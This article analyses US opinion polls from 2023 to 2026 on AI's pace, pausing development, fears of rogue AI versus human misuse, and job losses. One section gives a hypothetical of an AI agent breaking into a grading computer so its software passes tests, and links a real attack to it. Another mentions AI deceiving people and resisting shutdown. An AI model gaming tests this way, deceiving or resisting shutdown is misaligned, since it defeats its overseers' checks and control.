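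A "don't know" option could explain why the share of people telling YouGov that AI was advancing too fast fell during May 2026. In a poll for The Economist on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and 71% answered that it was moving too fast. At the end of the month, YouGov (2026) asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and 65% chose "too quickly", but this question also let people answer "don't know", and 12% did. Excluding them raises the "too quickly" share to 74% (65 of the remaining 88 points), three points above the earlier result. Chance alone could produce a difference of about five points in either direction.

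This calculation assumes that undecided people would divide like everybody else if they had to choose, which would make the late May result 74% too quickly, 25% right pace and 1% too slowly. They might instead settle for "about the right pace", and if all of them did, the result would be 65%, 34% and 1%. The early May poll, which had no "don't know" option, found 71%, 27% and 2%, which is much closer to the first set.

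The same adjustment changes how other polls compare. In February, 63% of Pew Research Center's respondents answered "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, 19% chose the right pace and 2% too slowly, so 75% of those with a view chose "too quickly". In AP-NORC's poll, where the three answers add up to 99%, the share was 65%. It was lower still in a January Fox News poll, where 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

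It isn't clear why AP-NORC and Fox News got lower figures than Pew and YouGov. The difference between probability and volunteer samples can't be the whole reason, because Pew also uses a probability panel. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, which may have made some people think of competition with other countries. That could also explain why 8% of its respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls. A poll could test this by naming the country to a randomly chosen half of its respondents.

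Older people are more likely to think that AI is moving too fast. In the early May poll, YouGov (2026) found that 79% of people aged 65 and over held this view, compared with 64% of those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also describes younger adults' views on the speed of AI as leaning negative.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought the pace was too fast, and it shouldn't count as support for slowing down, because an enthusiast who had underestimated the technology could give the same answer.

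### Speed weighed against something else

A complaint about speed costs the respondent nothing. Two polls from 2025 made people choose between caution and something they might lose by it.

In the Harris poll that Axios reported, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs, instead of quickly and with mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll from December in which going slowly could mean losing America's lead. About eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

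These majorities are larger than AP-NORC's 64%, but they don't show stronger support for caution. Neither question let people say the current pace was fine, so people who thought so had to pick a side. Leaving out the 27% in the AP-NORC poll who thought the pace was about right makes the polls more comparable, and raises the share for "too fast" to 89% (64 of the remaining 72 points). In the polls that mentioned a drawback of slowing down, the cautious side got about 80%. Mentioning a drawback probably moved some people toward favoring speed, although the polls also differ in date and sample.

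Both questions also made the cautious answer appealing, since few people would choose mistakes over getting something right. A careful approach also needn't be slower than the present one. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown but wrote that labs should move only as fast as they can train safely, so he could have given the careful answer without contradicting himself. The Fox result is evidence that mentioning China doesn't by itself turn most voters against caution. It doesn't show how many would accept a slowdown that let China catch up, because respondents weren't asked to assume that would happen.

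The drawback named in the question also affected which age group was more cautious. In the Harris poll, where the drawback was delayed breakthroughs, baby boomers were the most cautious generation by a wide margin. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to support the slower approach. Older voters may take rivalry with China more seriously, or care less about early access to new products. The claim that older Americans want AI slowed more than younger ones do is safe only for questions that mention no drawback.

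### A halt with a condition

Polls about pausing AI began soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. YouGov asked about a pause on some kinds of AI development in three different wordings, and found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition. In one wording, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) then ran a more neutral version, saying only that "some" had signed and adding that other technology leaders disagreed. Among 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

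Rethink Priorities thought its neutral wording might explain the lower support it found. Mentioning the opposition is unlikely to be the main reason, because one of YouGov's three versions included a short statement against the pause and still got 60% support. Rethink Priorities also drew its respondents from a different pool of volunteers, which may have mattered as much as the wording.

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, only 8% wanted AI development to speed up, but three times that share opposed a pause in the Rethink Priorities survey. Many people evidently want neither faster development nor a pause.

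In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports overlapping majorities for slow, regulated development and for an immediate pause until safety is proven. These results don't fit neatly with the CBS headline.

Before giving those answers, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled humans, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them, and rated the benefits and risks of each. The descriptions mentioned both supporters and critics, but they also said that expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which may have made a pause seem more urgent. People who answer the CBS question without this preparation are reacting to whatever they already associate with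 AI.

The majorities could overlap because respondents rated each approach separately, from strong support to strong opposition. Some people supported approaches that exclude one another. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group. Each percentage measures how many people find an approach acceptable, which is usually more than would choose it over the others.

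When Bryson Gillette asked how developers should go about building advanced AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. That answer would stop only one line of development, and most people did not choose it even after all they had read about the risks. In total, 64% either chose "never" or wanted development only after confirmation that people could control the technology and make it safe. Like the combined total for "stop" and "slow" in the CBS poll, this figure includes people who would let development continue.

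### How a pause can win by 46 points and lose by 45

AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between three policies, two at a time. The first was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal. The second, guardrails, would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The third would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved them safe. AIPI labelled the third policy a ban, but it is a pause because it has a condition for ending.

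The results were:

- guardrails over no regulation, by 78% to 8%;
- the pause over no regulation, by 63% to 17%;
- guardrails over the pause, by 66% to 21%.

The same people answered all three questions. The pause was chosen over no regulation by 63%, and guardrails were chosen over the pause by 66%. These shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents did both. Those choices are consistent, because someone who likes guardrails best, a pause second and no regulation least will support a pause over no regulation but reject it when a milder option is available.

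Majorities for a pause and for "not stop" can both be real because the questions offer different alternatives. A question that asks only whether people support a pause leaves them to imagine the alternative, and many probably imagine the companies carrying on as before. A question that lists several speeds gives them a milder way to object. The CBS finding that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped corresponds to AIPI's result for guardrails, while the Future of Life Institute's finding that two-thirds support a pause is closer to AIPI's 63%. A politician who proposed a pause could expect it to be popular until an opponent proposed strict safety rules instead.

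The condition "until safety is proven" might also mean six months of testing to one person and decades to another. Anyone who supports the pause but thinks no test could ever prove a powerful AI system safe is in effect choosing a stop. Neither survey asked how long people thought the pause would last.

The AIPI poll also included a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. This isn't quite the same policy, because it covers only systems smarter than humans. Respondents also had no alternative to choose, and survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. Support for some kind of conditional halt was therefore 82%, 63% or 21% in the same poll, depending on the question, and a campaigner could quote whichever figure suited them.

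| Kind of question | Pollster and sponsor | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January 2026; voters | Too quickly, right pace or too slowly | 59% / 33% / 6% |
| Present speed | Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; adults | Too quickly, about right, too slowly or not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Present speed | YouGov for The Economist | 9–11 May 2026; 1,549 adult citizens | Too fast, right pace or too slowly | 71% / 27% / 2% |
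| Present speed | YouGov for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026; 1,604 adult citizens | Too quickly, about right, too slowly or don't know | 65% / 22% / 1% / 12% |
| Present speed | YouGov for The Economist | 25–27 July 2026; 1,559 adult citizens | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 63% / 24% / 2% |
| Present speed | AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
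| Speed against a price | Harris, for Axios | 2025; Americans | Slow and right, or fast with mistakes | 77% / 23% |
| Speed against a price | Fox News, in Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Care to manage risks, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / 20% |
| Conditional or temporary halt | Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% / 25% |
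| Conditional or temporary halt | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support for a pause until safety is proven, rated on its own | Just under two-thirds in support |
| Conditional or temporary halt | AIPI | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Pause or no regulation | 63% / 17% |
| Conditional or temporary halt | AIPI | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Pause or guardrails | 21% / 66% |

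### Has opinion moved?

Concern about the pace of AI may have grown since 2024, but Verasight's January 2024 survey and Pew's February 2026 survey can't show by how much, because they asked different questions. Verasight asked what should happen, and 47% favoured slowing AI. Pew asked about the present speed, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Even the May polls, which both asked about the present speed, differed by six points within three weeks, largely because one allowed "don't know".

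The Economist series comes closest to repeating a pace question. YouGov offered the same three answers at the end of May and in late July, and the share choosing "too quickly" went from 65% to 63%. The margin of error on that change is nearly five points, so there is no sign of movement over the summer.

Republicans may have become less likely to think AI is advancing too quickly. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought so. In July the figures were 68%, 65% and 56%. With roughly 500 Republicans in each poll, their ten-point fall is only slightly larger than the margin of error on the change, which is about eight points. Among three groups, one shift of that size could easily be chance. AP-NORC's 54% for Republicans in September makes the fall a little more believable, but it comes from a separate poll that used a different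 question.

Those two months came before the September quarrel over a slowdown, and the Economist series offers little evidence about opinion afterward. YouGov (2026) interviewed registered voters on 18–21 September instead of adult citizens, so its results on AI aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The AP-NORC poll was taken after the quarrel began. Its 64% is within a point of what Pew found in February and YouGov in late May and July, even though it had no large "don't know" group to lower the figure. These polls don't show that Amodei's essay and the news coverage persuaded many more people that AI was moving too fast.

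A longer view requires a question about something other than pace. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023, during the first months of public experience with chatbots. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, even though the technology has improved enormously.

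Concern may still have grown stronger among people who already felt it, which the Pew question can't measure. Balara reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, which exceeds the margin of error of about four points on that change. So a majority has leaned toward caution for at least three years, and by the end of 2025 more of that majority probably felt strongly.

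### Do campaign groups' polls lean toward their cause?

The Future of Life Institute and AIPI both want stricter control of AI, and both publish polls in which the public agrees with them. A sceptic can reasonably suspect the wording, the question order and the choice of results to publish.

Question order is a problem in the AIPI poll. Respondents answered more than a dozen questions about AI before choosing between a pause and no regulation, and several of those questions mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. One began by stating as fact that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems". In YouGov's early May poll, by contrast, the pace question was the first one about AI and followed questions on gun laws, immigration and affirmative action, so respondents had not just been reminded of AI's risks.

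Even so, AIPI's results are similar to those of pollsters with no stake in AI policy when the questions are similar. After mentioning foreign competitors on one side and national security risks on the other, AIPI asked whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for safety. Respondents chose safety review by 69% to 19%, with 12% unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, the split was 78% to 22%, almost the same as in the Fox News poll that mentioned China. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the Fox poll together, so a hidden lean toward AI regulation is unlikely.

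Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found more support for safety rules than the campaign group AIPI did. It reported that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while AIPI found 71% support for a bill requiring safety tests before release and 65% for a formal government review. AIPI told respondents opponents' views of each proposal, including that it would slow innovation, which probably lowered its figures. The September quarrel may also have raised Quinnipiac's figure.

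The 2023 polls on a pause also don't show the expected bias toward the sponsor's view. Rethink Priorities, which treats AI risk as a serious problem, found less support for a pause than the commercial pollster did, because it took care to write a more neutral question. At least in these examples, the sponsor's interest matters less than how carefully the question is written.

Bryson Gillette's survey is harder to check because no news or university poll in the table asked about a pause until safety is proven. The firm's margin of error of ±2.2 points matches a simple random sample of 2,000 people, with no allowance for weighting. With the design effect of CBS's May poll, it would be about ±2.8, which makes little difference to a majority of nearly two-thirds. The survey's long introduction to the subject and its lack of a milder alternative are better reasons for caution.

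Comparing published results can't reveal questions that a group asked but didn't publish, or correct for its choice of subject. AIPI advocates AI safety rules, and its three-way comparison offers an appealing version of such rules, an unappealing version of no regulation and a drastic third option. It leaves out alternatives such as voluntary standards with strict liability for harm, which might have drawn support away from the guardrails. This objection applies less to the finding that AI is moving too fast, because AP-NORC, Pew, Fox News and YouGov all reached it without a campaign group choosing the question. The recent majorities for a pause come only from campaign groups' polls, and an independent pollster needs to repeat the question with guardrails, or simply "slow", among the answers.

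## Fear that AI will harm people, by itself or in human hands

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, CBS News reported. An even larger share had a second worry, most likely that people will use the models to harm others. In a poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, respondents were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own to cause harm.

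### A system with the wrong aim, or a user with a bad one

AI can do harm on its own when training leaves it with an aim its makers did not intend. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its software pass a set of tests. Breaking into the computer that grades the tests is easier than repairing the software, so the agent breaks in. It needs no ill will toward anyone to do this. According to Amodei, the July attack on Hugging Face was this kind of harm.

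Misuse requires only a working AI system and someone who wants to do harm. A criminal might have a model find a weakness in a hospital's network and write a program that locks patients' records until the hospital pays. A more obedient model would make this worse. Models that refuse such requests, better security, or the police could help protect the hospital.

A slowdown does more against rogue systems than against misuse. It gives researchers time to learn why models go wrong before stronger ones arrive, which was Amodei's reason for wanting it. It would also delay stronger tools for criminals and give hospitals longer to repair their networks, but criminals would keep the models they already have. So if people fear misuse more, many of those who want AI slowed may have a different reason from his, and some might be satisfied with strict controls on use instead.

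### How many people are worried, and how much

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

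The 73% who were concerned about human survival don't necessarily all believe in rogue AI. The question doesn't specify who or what would cause the threat, so someone who pictures terrorists using AI to design a virus could also answer "very concerned". There must be many such people. Since 52% feared misuse more and only 27% were unconcerned about survival or gave no answer, at least 25% of adults were concerned about survival but thought misuse was the bigger danger.

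A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned, because the loss would be so large, so the level of concern doesn't show how likely people think catastrophe is. Questions about the size of the risk come closer to measuring what people expect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll with a similar majority, which may be the same poll. The word "terrified" in that title is too strong for people who call a risk moderate.

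Quinnipiac's poll let people pick only one of misuse and autonomous agents, so many of the 52% who picked misuse may fear agents nearly as much. CBS found a majority worried about models acting on their own, which would be hard to explain if only the 33% who picked agents in Quinnipiac's poll had that fear.

Quinnipiac's methods are very different from CBS's. Quinnipiac's live interviewers call randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers, and its samples regularly exceed 1,000 people. In July, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted its national sample by region, gender, age, education, race, party identification and 2024 vote. If the September poll had 1,000 respondents and the same design effect as CBS's May poll, the margin of error on the 19-point lead of misuse over agents would be about seven points. Paid volunteers and AI programs that fill in forms are much less of a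 problem on the telephone. But some people may give a stranger on the phone the answer that sounds more responsible, which is probably "concerned" rather than "not concerned at all".

Opinion on how serious the risks are differs sharply by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of registered voters for The Economist on 18–21 September. With about 500 voters from each party, the margin of error on the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about seven points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the other 71% of Republicans may still have been worried, since they could have chosen a milder answer than "very serious".

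### Has the fear grown?

Only repeated questions can answer this. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and Quinnipiac reported the same item again in September:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
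| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share of people who expected harm rose by 11 points in the first year, about twice the margin of error for such a change if each poll had 1,000 respondents. The share who were optimistic fell by four points, and the share with no opinion by seven. Much of the growth in pessimism may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, although individuals could have moved in any direction between the polls.

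The figure hardly changed between March and September, even though the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay both came in those months. Fear of catastrophe may still have risen, because someone can become more afraid of rogue agents without expecting AI to make shopping or office work worse.

A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also found that attitudes toward AI had worsened. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, including nearly half of those under 30. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, according to Gallup (2026). The overall share is well below Quinnipiac's 53%, perhaps partly because Gallup asked what AI does now and Quinnipiac asked what it will do.

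Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half of respondents said they were worried, including 48% of daily users, so unfamiliarity with AI can't be the main source of the worry.

YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the title of its September article, but any increase could be partly due to that poll's switch to surveying registered voters.

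### Does fear explain the wish to slow AI?

Quinnipiac University also asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. "Slow down" got 47%, more than the 30% for a pause on developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The campaign groups' findings on a pause needed an independent test, and this question comes close to one. The median respondent wanted AI slowed, as in the CBS headline.

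In the poll, 77% of adults wanted slower AI development and 73% were concerned about human survival. These totals don't show how many people belong to both groups, beyond a minimum of 50% of adults, or whether fear is why people want AI slowed. If every concerned person wanted slower development, only 15% of the others did. At the other extreme, 68% of the concerned and all of the others wanted it, which would make concerned people less likely to want AI slowed. That is hard to believe, but ruling it out requires a crosstab of worry by preferred pace.

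The totals show that fear for human survival and the wish for caution are partly separate. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported from the same poll that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation. So at least 8% of adults put safety first without being concerned about survival. They may have been thinking of fraud or faulty medical advice. Also, 38% were very concerned but only 30% chose the pause, so at least 8% of adults were very concerned and didn't choose it.

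Even if a crosstab showed a strong correlation between fear of AI and support for slowing it, the cause would remain unclear. Fear may lead people to want a slowdown. But people who want AI slowed for another reason, such as anger about a nearby data center, may then agree with predictions that AI will do harm. Distrust of technology companies could also produce both answers.

Party is another possible common cause. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on very serious risks is close to the 22-point gap that AP-NORC found later that month on whether AI is developing too fast. Similar gaps would be expected if fear drove opinion about pace, but also if Democrats were reacting against Trump, and Republicans siding with him, on both questions. In early May, well before Trump's dispute with the AI companies, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was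 advancing too fast, a gap of only nine points. The comparison somewhat supports the partisan explanation, though the pollsters and wording differ.

A pollster could remove the effect of party by comparing worried and unworried people within each party. The pollster could go further with a split-ballot experiment, in which only half the sample would read about the Hugging Face attack before the pace question. If more people in that half than in the other half chose "slow" or "stop", that would show that fear can change people's views on pace, though not where their present views came from.

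Two published results come fairly close to linking worry about AI with views on policy. In March, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want it restricted. But that finding is about work and how AI is used, not how fast it is developed. The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about motives. Majorities called the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, and people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge were even more likely to say so.

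The second finding is weaker than it looks. The test gave respondents credit for knowledge if they recognised that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe this have more reason to be afraid, so the score partly measures the fear it is supposed to explain. Majorities also called the benefits a good reason to develop such AI, which means many respondents accepted both reasons. Fear is very probably one cause of people wanting to slow AI, but no published figure shows how much it contributes.

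### Would people mention this fear if nobody asked?

A sceptic can object that pollsters create the fear by asking about it. A question about AI and human survival makes people think about extinction, and few want to say that extinction doesn't concern them.

Answers to open questions partly support the objection. In a Pew Research Center survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate AI's risks for society and then give the main reason for their rating in their own words. Among the 57% who rated the risks high or very high, the most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. If each person gave one reason, fear of rogue systems, or of misuse, was the main reason for fewer than half of that 57%, which is under 29% of all adults and far below 73%.

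Other surveys have had similar results. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask people open-ended questions about AI, the second most common topic was the accuracy and bias of information. The truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed put job losses first. When YouGov (2024) asked people to choose words for their feelings about AI, 49% chose "concerned" and only 22% chose "scared", so many of the 73% are probably concerned but not scared.

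But open questions miss real worries, because people mention what comes to mind first. After the 2008 election, in the middle of a financial crisis, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. 58% chose the economy when it was on a list of answers, but only 35% named it when there was no list.

People also don't agree with every alarming statement in a poll. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but only 39.7% agreed that it would let us control nature in ways humans shouldn't. 51.7% agreed that the unintended outcomes would be valuable, so at least 21% expected both harmful and valuable ones. Some of them may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, but it is also reasonable to expect both.

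Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm, which makes it harder for respondents to simply agree. In March, 64% expected more harm than good from AI in education, and 55% expected the same in daily life. For health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the wording alone caused the pessimism, respondents should have been about as pessimistic about health care as about education.

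So the 73% is better evidence of how many people accept the worry once somebody raises it than of how many already had it in mind. The share who already had it in mind may have grown since Pew asked its open question in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay. A pollster could measure both in one survey by asking people to name their worries about AI before showing them any list.

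## Hope for scientific advances and worry about jobs

CBS News's September poll found more pessimism than optimism about AI, but Americans were hopeful about scientific advances. They were also concerned that AI may take jobs. Both the hope and the worry assume that AI works as intended. A working model could do an accountant's job correctly and at low cost, and the same ability might help a laboratory find a new drug. The safety work for which Amodei wanted more time would do little to protect the accountant's job, except by delaying the models that could take it over.

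Slowing AI can help workers even if the same number of jobs eventually disappear. Suppose AI will eliminate 20% of the jobs in a trade where 3% of workers retire each year. If the losses are spread over ten years, retirements would cover all of them and nobody would have to be dismissed. If they happen over two years, retirements would cover only 6 of the 20 percentage points. So people who fear for jobs have a reason to want AI slowed even if they have never thought about rogue agents.

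### Do more people now expect job losses?

In CBS polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 42% in March 2025 to 46% that autumn and 65% in May 2026. Most of this rise came when CBS changed the question, so it may not all reflect growing pessimism.

In March 2025, CBS News asked people what AI would do to the number of jobs "in your field of work" in the next ten years or so. The autumn question was the same. In May 2026, it asked about jobs "available in the U.S." and set no time limit. A nurse who thinks AI will replace drivers and translators, but not nurses, would expect no effect when asked about their own field and fewer jobs when asked about the whole country.

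People also tend to rate their own situation more favourably than the country's. In the autumn 2025 CBS News poll, 51% described their own finances as good, but only 33% said the same of the national economy. That 18-point gap is almost as large as the 19-point rise on jobs between that poll and May 2026, so the new wording could account for the whole rise.

The two 2025 polls are easier to compare, but CBS asked only people with jobs in March and all adults in the autumn. This difference may not matter much, since CBS News' *poll finds negativity on economy, job market and concerns about AI's impact* reported a negative outlook among both workers and non-workers in the autumn. If six in ten respondents had jobs in March, the four-point rise has a margin of error of about four points, so it could be due to chance.

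Polls that kept the same wording show a smaller but more believable increase in pessimism about jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on its survey with Bentley University, 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. According to TechSpot, the share in Pew's polls who expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% in two years. Pessimism has therefore probably grown by six or seven points, rather than the 23 points between CBS's first and latest results.

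| Pollster and date | Question | Fewer jobs | More jobs | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, March 2025 | Own field, next ten years; workers only | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| CBS News, autumn 2025 | Own field, next ten years; all adults | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | United States, no time limit | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Pew, in TechSpot, June 2026 | Next 20 years | 71% | 5% | – |
| Gallup, 2026 | United States, next ten years | 79% | 6% | – |

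The 6% in the last row comes from Semafor. Surprisingly, three times as many people expected more jobs in CBS's May poll as in the Gallup and Pew surveys. CBS's question set no time limit, so some people could have been thinking of data center construction this year. That may have mattered more than careless clicking in CBS's opt-in sample, which can't be the main reason. If the true figure were 5%, nearly half the sample would have had to click at random among the three answers to produce 18%.

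The parties also differed in May, when 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected fewer jobs.

CBS repeated one related question almost word for word in 2025, and the answers became more negative. In March, 37% thought the development of AI and AI companies would be good for the economy and 45% thought it would be bad. By autumn, 25% thought it would be good and 57% thought it would be bad. The margin of error on each change is about three points. The share answering "good" fell by 20 points among people under 30, from 52% to 32%, and by ten points in every older age group.

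Question order may have exaggerated the change. In March the question came in the middle of a series about AI, but in autumn it followed questions about prices and the job market, which many people thought were getting worse. People who have just described a bad economy may be more inclined to think AI will damage it.

### Which tasks people would give to AI

In March 2026, CBS News asked people which tasks on a list they would be comfortable letting AI do. They were comfortable with impersonal or boring ones, such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age.

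These preferences partly follow what people think AI is good at. In a CBS News poll a year earlier, 63% said AI was better than humans at finding things on the internet, and 62% said it was better at correcting writing and grammar. Only 12% said it was better at driving a car, while 65% said it was worse.

Skill is only part of the explanation, though. In the same 2025 poll, 57% thought AI was at least as good as humans at financial and economic decisions, and 52% thought the same of medical diagnoses. CBS suggests that people also care about how directly a task affects them. A missed tumour can kill, so it matters far more than a missed comma. Someone who thinks AI and doctors are equally accurate may still want a doctor who can answer questions and take responsibility.

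Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people had fallen since 2023 by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people, not better. So Americans came to think AI was more capable while they became more pessimistic about jobs. These views are consistent, because more capable AI is more likely to replace workers.

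Customers' reluctance may protect some jobs, but employers make many of the decisions about replacing workers. In a May CBS News poll, 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 71% said the companies were trying to encourage its use for scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have believed both.

People can also be reluctant to accept an AI diagnosis and still hope that AI will advance medical research. A drug discovered with AI would still go through clinical trials, and a doctor would still prescribe it.

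### Young adults have cooled most

Gallup found that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose in 2026 to 39%, about the same as in 2023 (40%). But among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

The youngest adults also became more pessimistic about work. In one year, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published a month before the CBS poll, reported a similar trend in Pew's results.

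It is less clear whether young people are now more worried about jobs than their elders. Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll. In Gallup's survey, however, people aged 45 to 59 were still more likely than young adults to expect fewer jobs (84% to 75%). Younger people were also less pessimistic in CBS News's May poll, and CBS News suggested that their greater familiarity with AI might be why. But familiarity can't be reassuring them much, because Gallup found that both familiarity with AI and negative views of it had increased in every age group.

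The difference between the country's jobs and one's own may explain some of the disagreement. In May, YouGov found that young adults were more likely than older Americans to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. People starting a career have about forty years of work ahead of them, so they have more to lose than retired people if AI replaces jobs.

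### Is AI good or bad for society?

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October poll for ABC, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Only 2% called it extremely good, while 17% called it extremely bad. The poll supports CBS's finding that pessimism outweighs optimism, and it used a probability panel rather than paid volunteers.

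The size of the optimistic minority depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. The ABC poll did not. Gallup included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and YouGov (2026) offered a similar one in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade.

| Poll | Question | Positive | Equal or don't know | Negative |
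|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, March 2025 | Will AI solve or create more problems? | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Impact on the United States | 17% | – | 42% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 16% | 27% | 47% |
| Gallup, 2026 | More good or more harm? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Good or bad for society? | 42% | – | 57% |

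The positive share varies much more (9% to 42%) than the negative share (39% to 57%). Nearly two-thirds of Gallup's middle group would have had to answer "good" to ABC's question to produce the October result. This comparison is rough because the polls differ in date and wording, but it suggests that many Americans with mixed feelings lean toward a positive view of AI when they have to choose. These people would be likely to support slowing AI without stopping it.

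People rated AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% called it good for them personally, so at least 8% of adults thought it was good for them but not for society. In the same poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, including majorities in every age, party and income group. Only 34% saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier.

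*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. People expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs, and overall sentiment toward AI scored 42 out of 100. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the majority who told CBS in 2025 that AI would be bad for the economy. Output can rise while the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies, and a person who loses a job may reasonably call that a bad economy.

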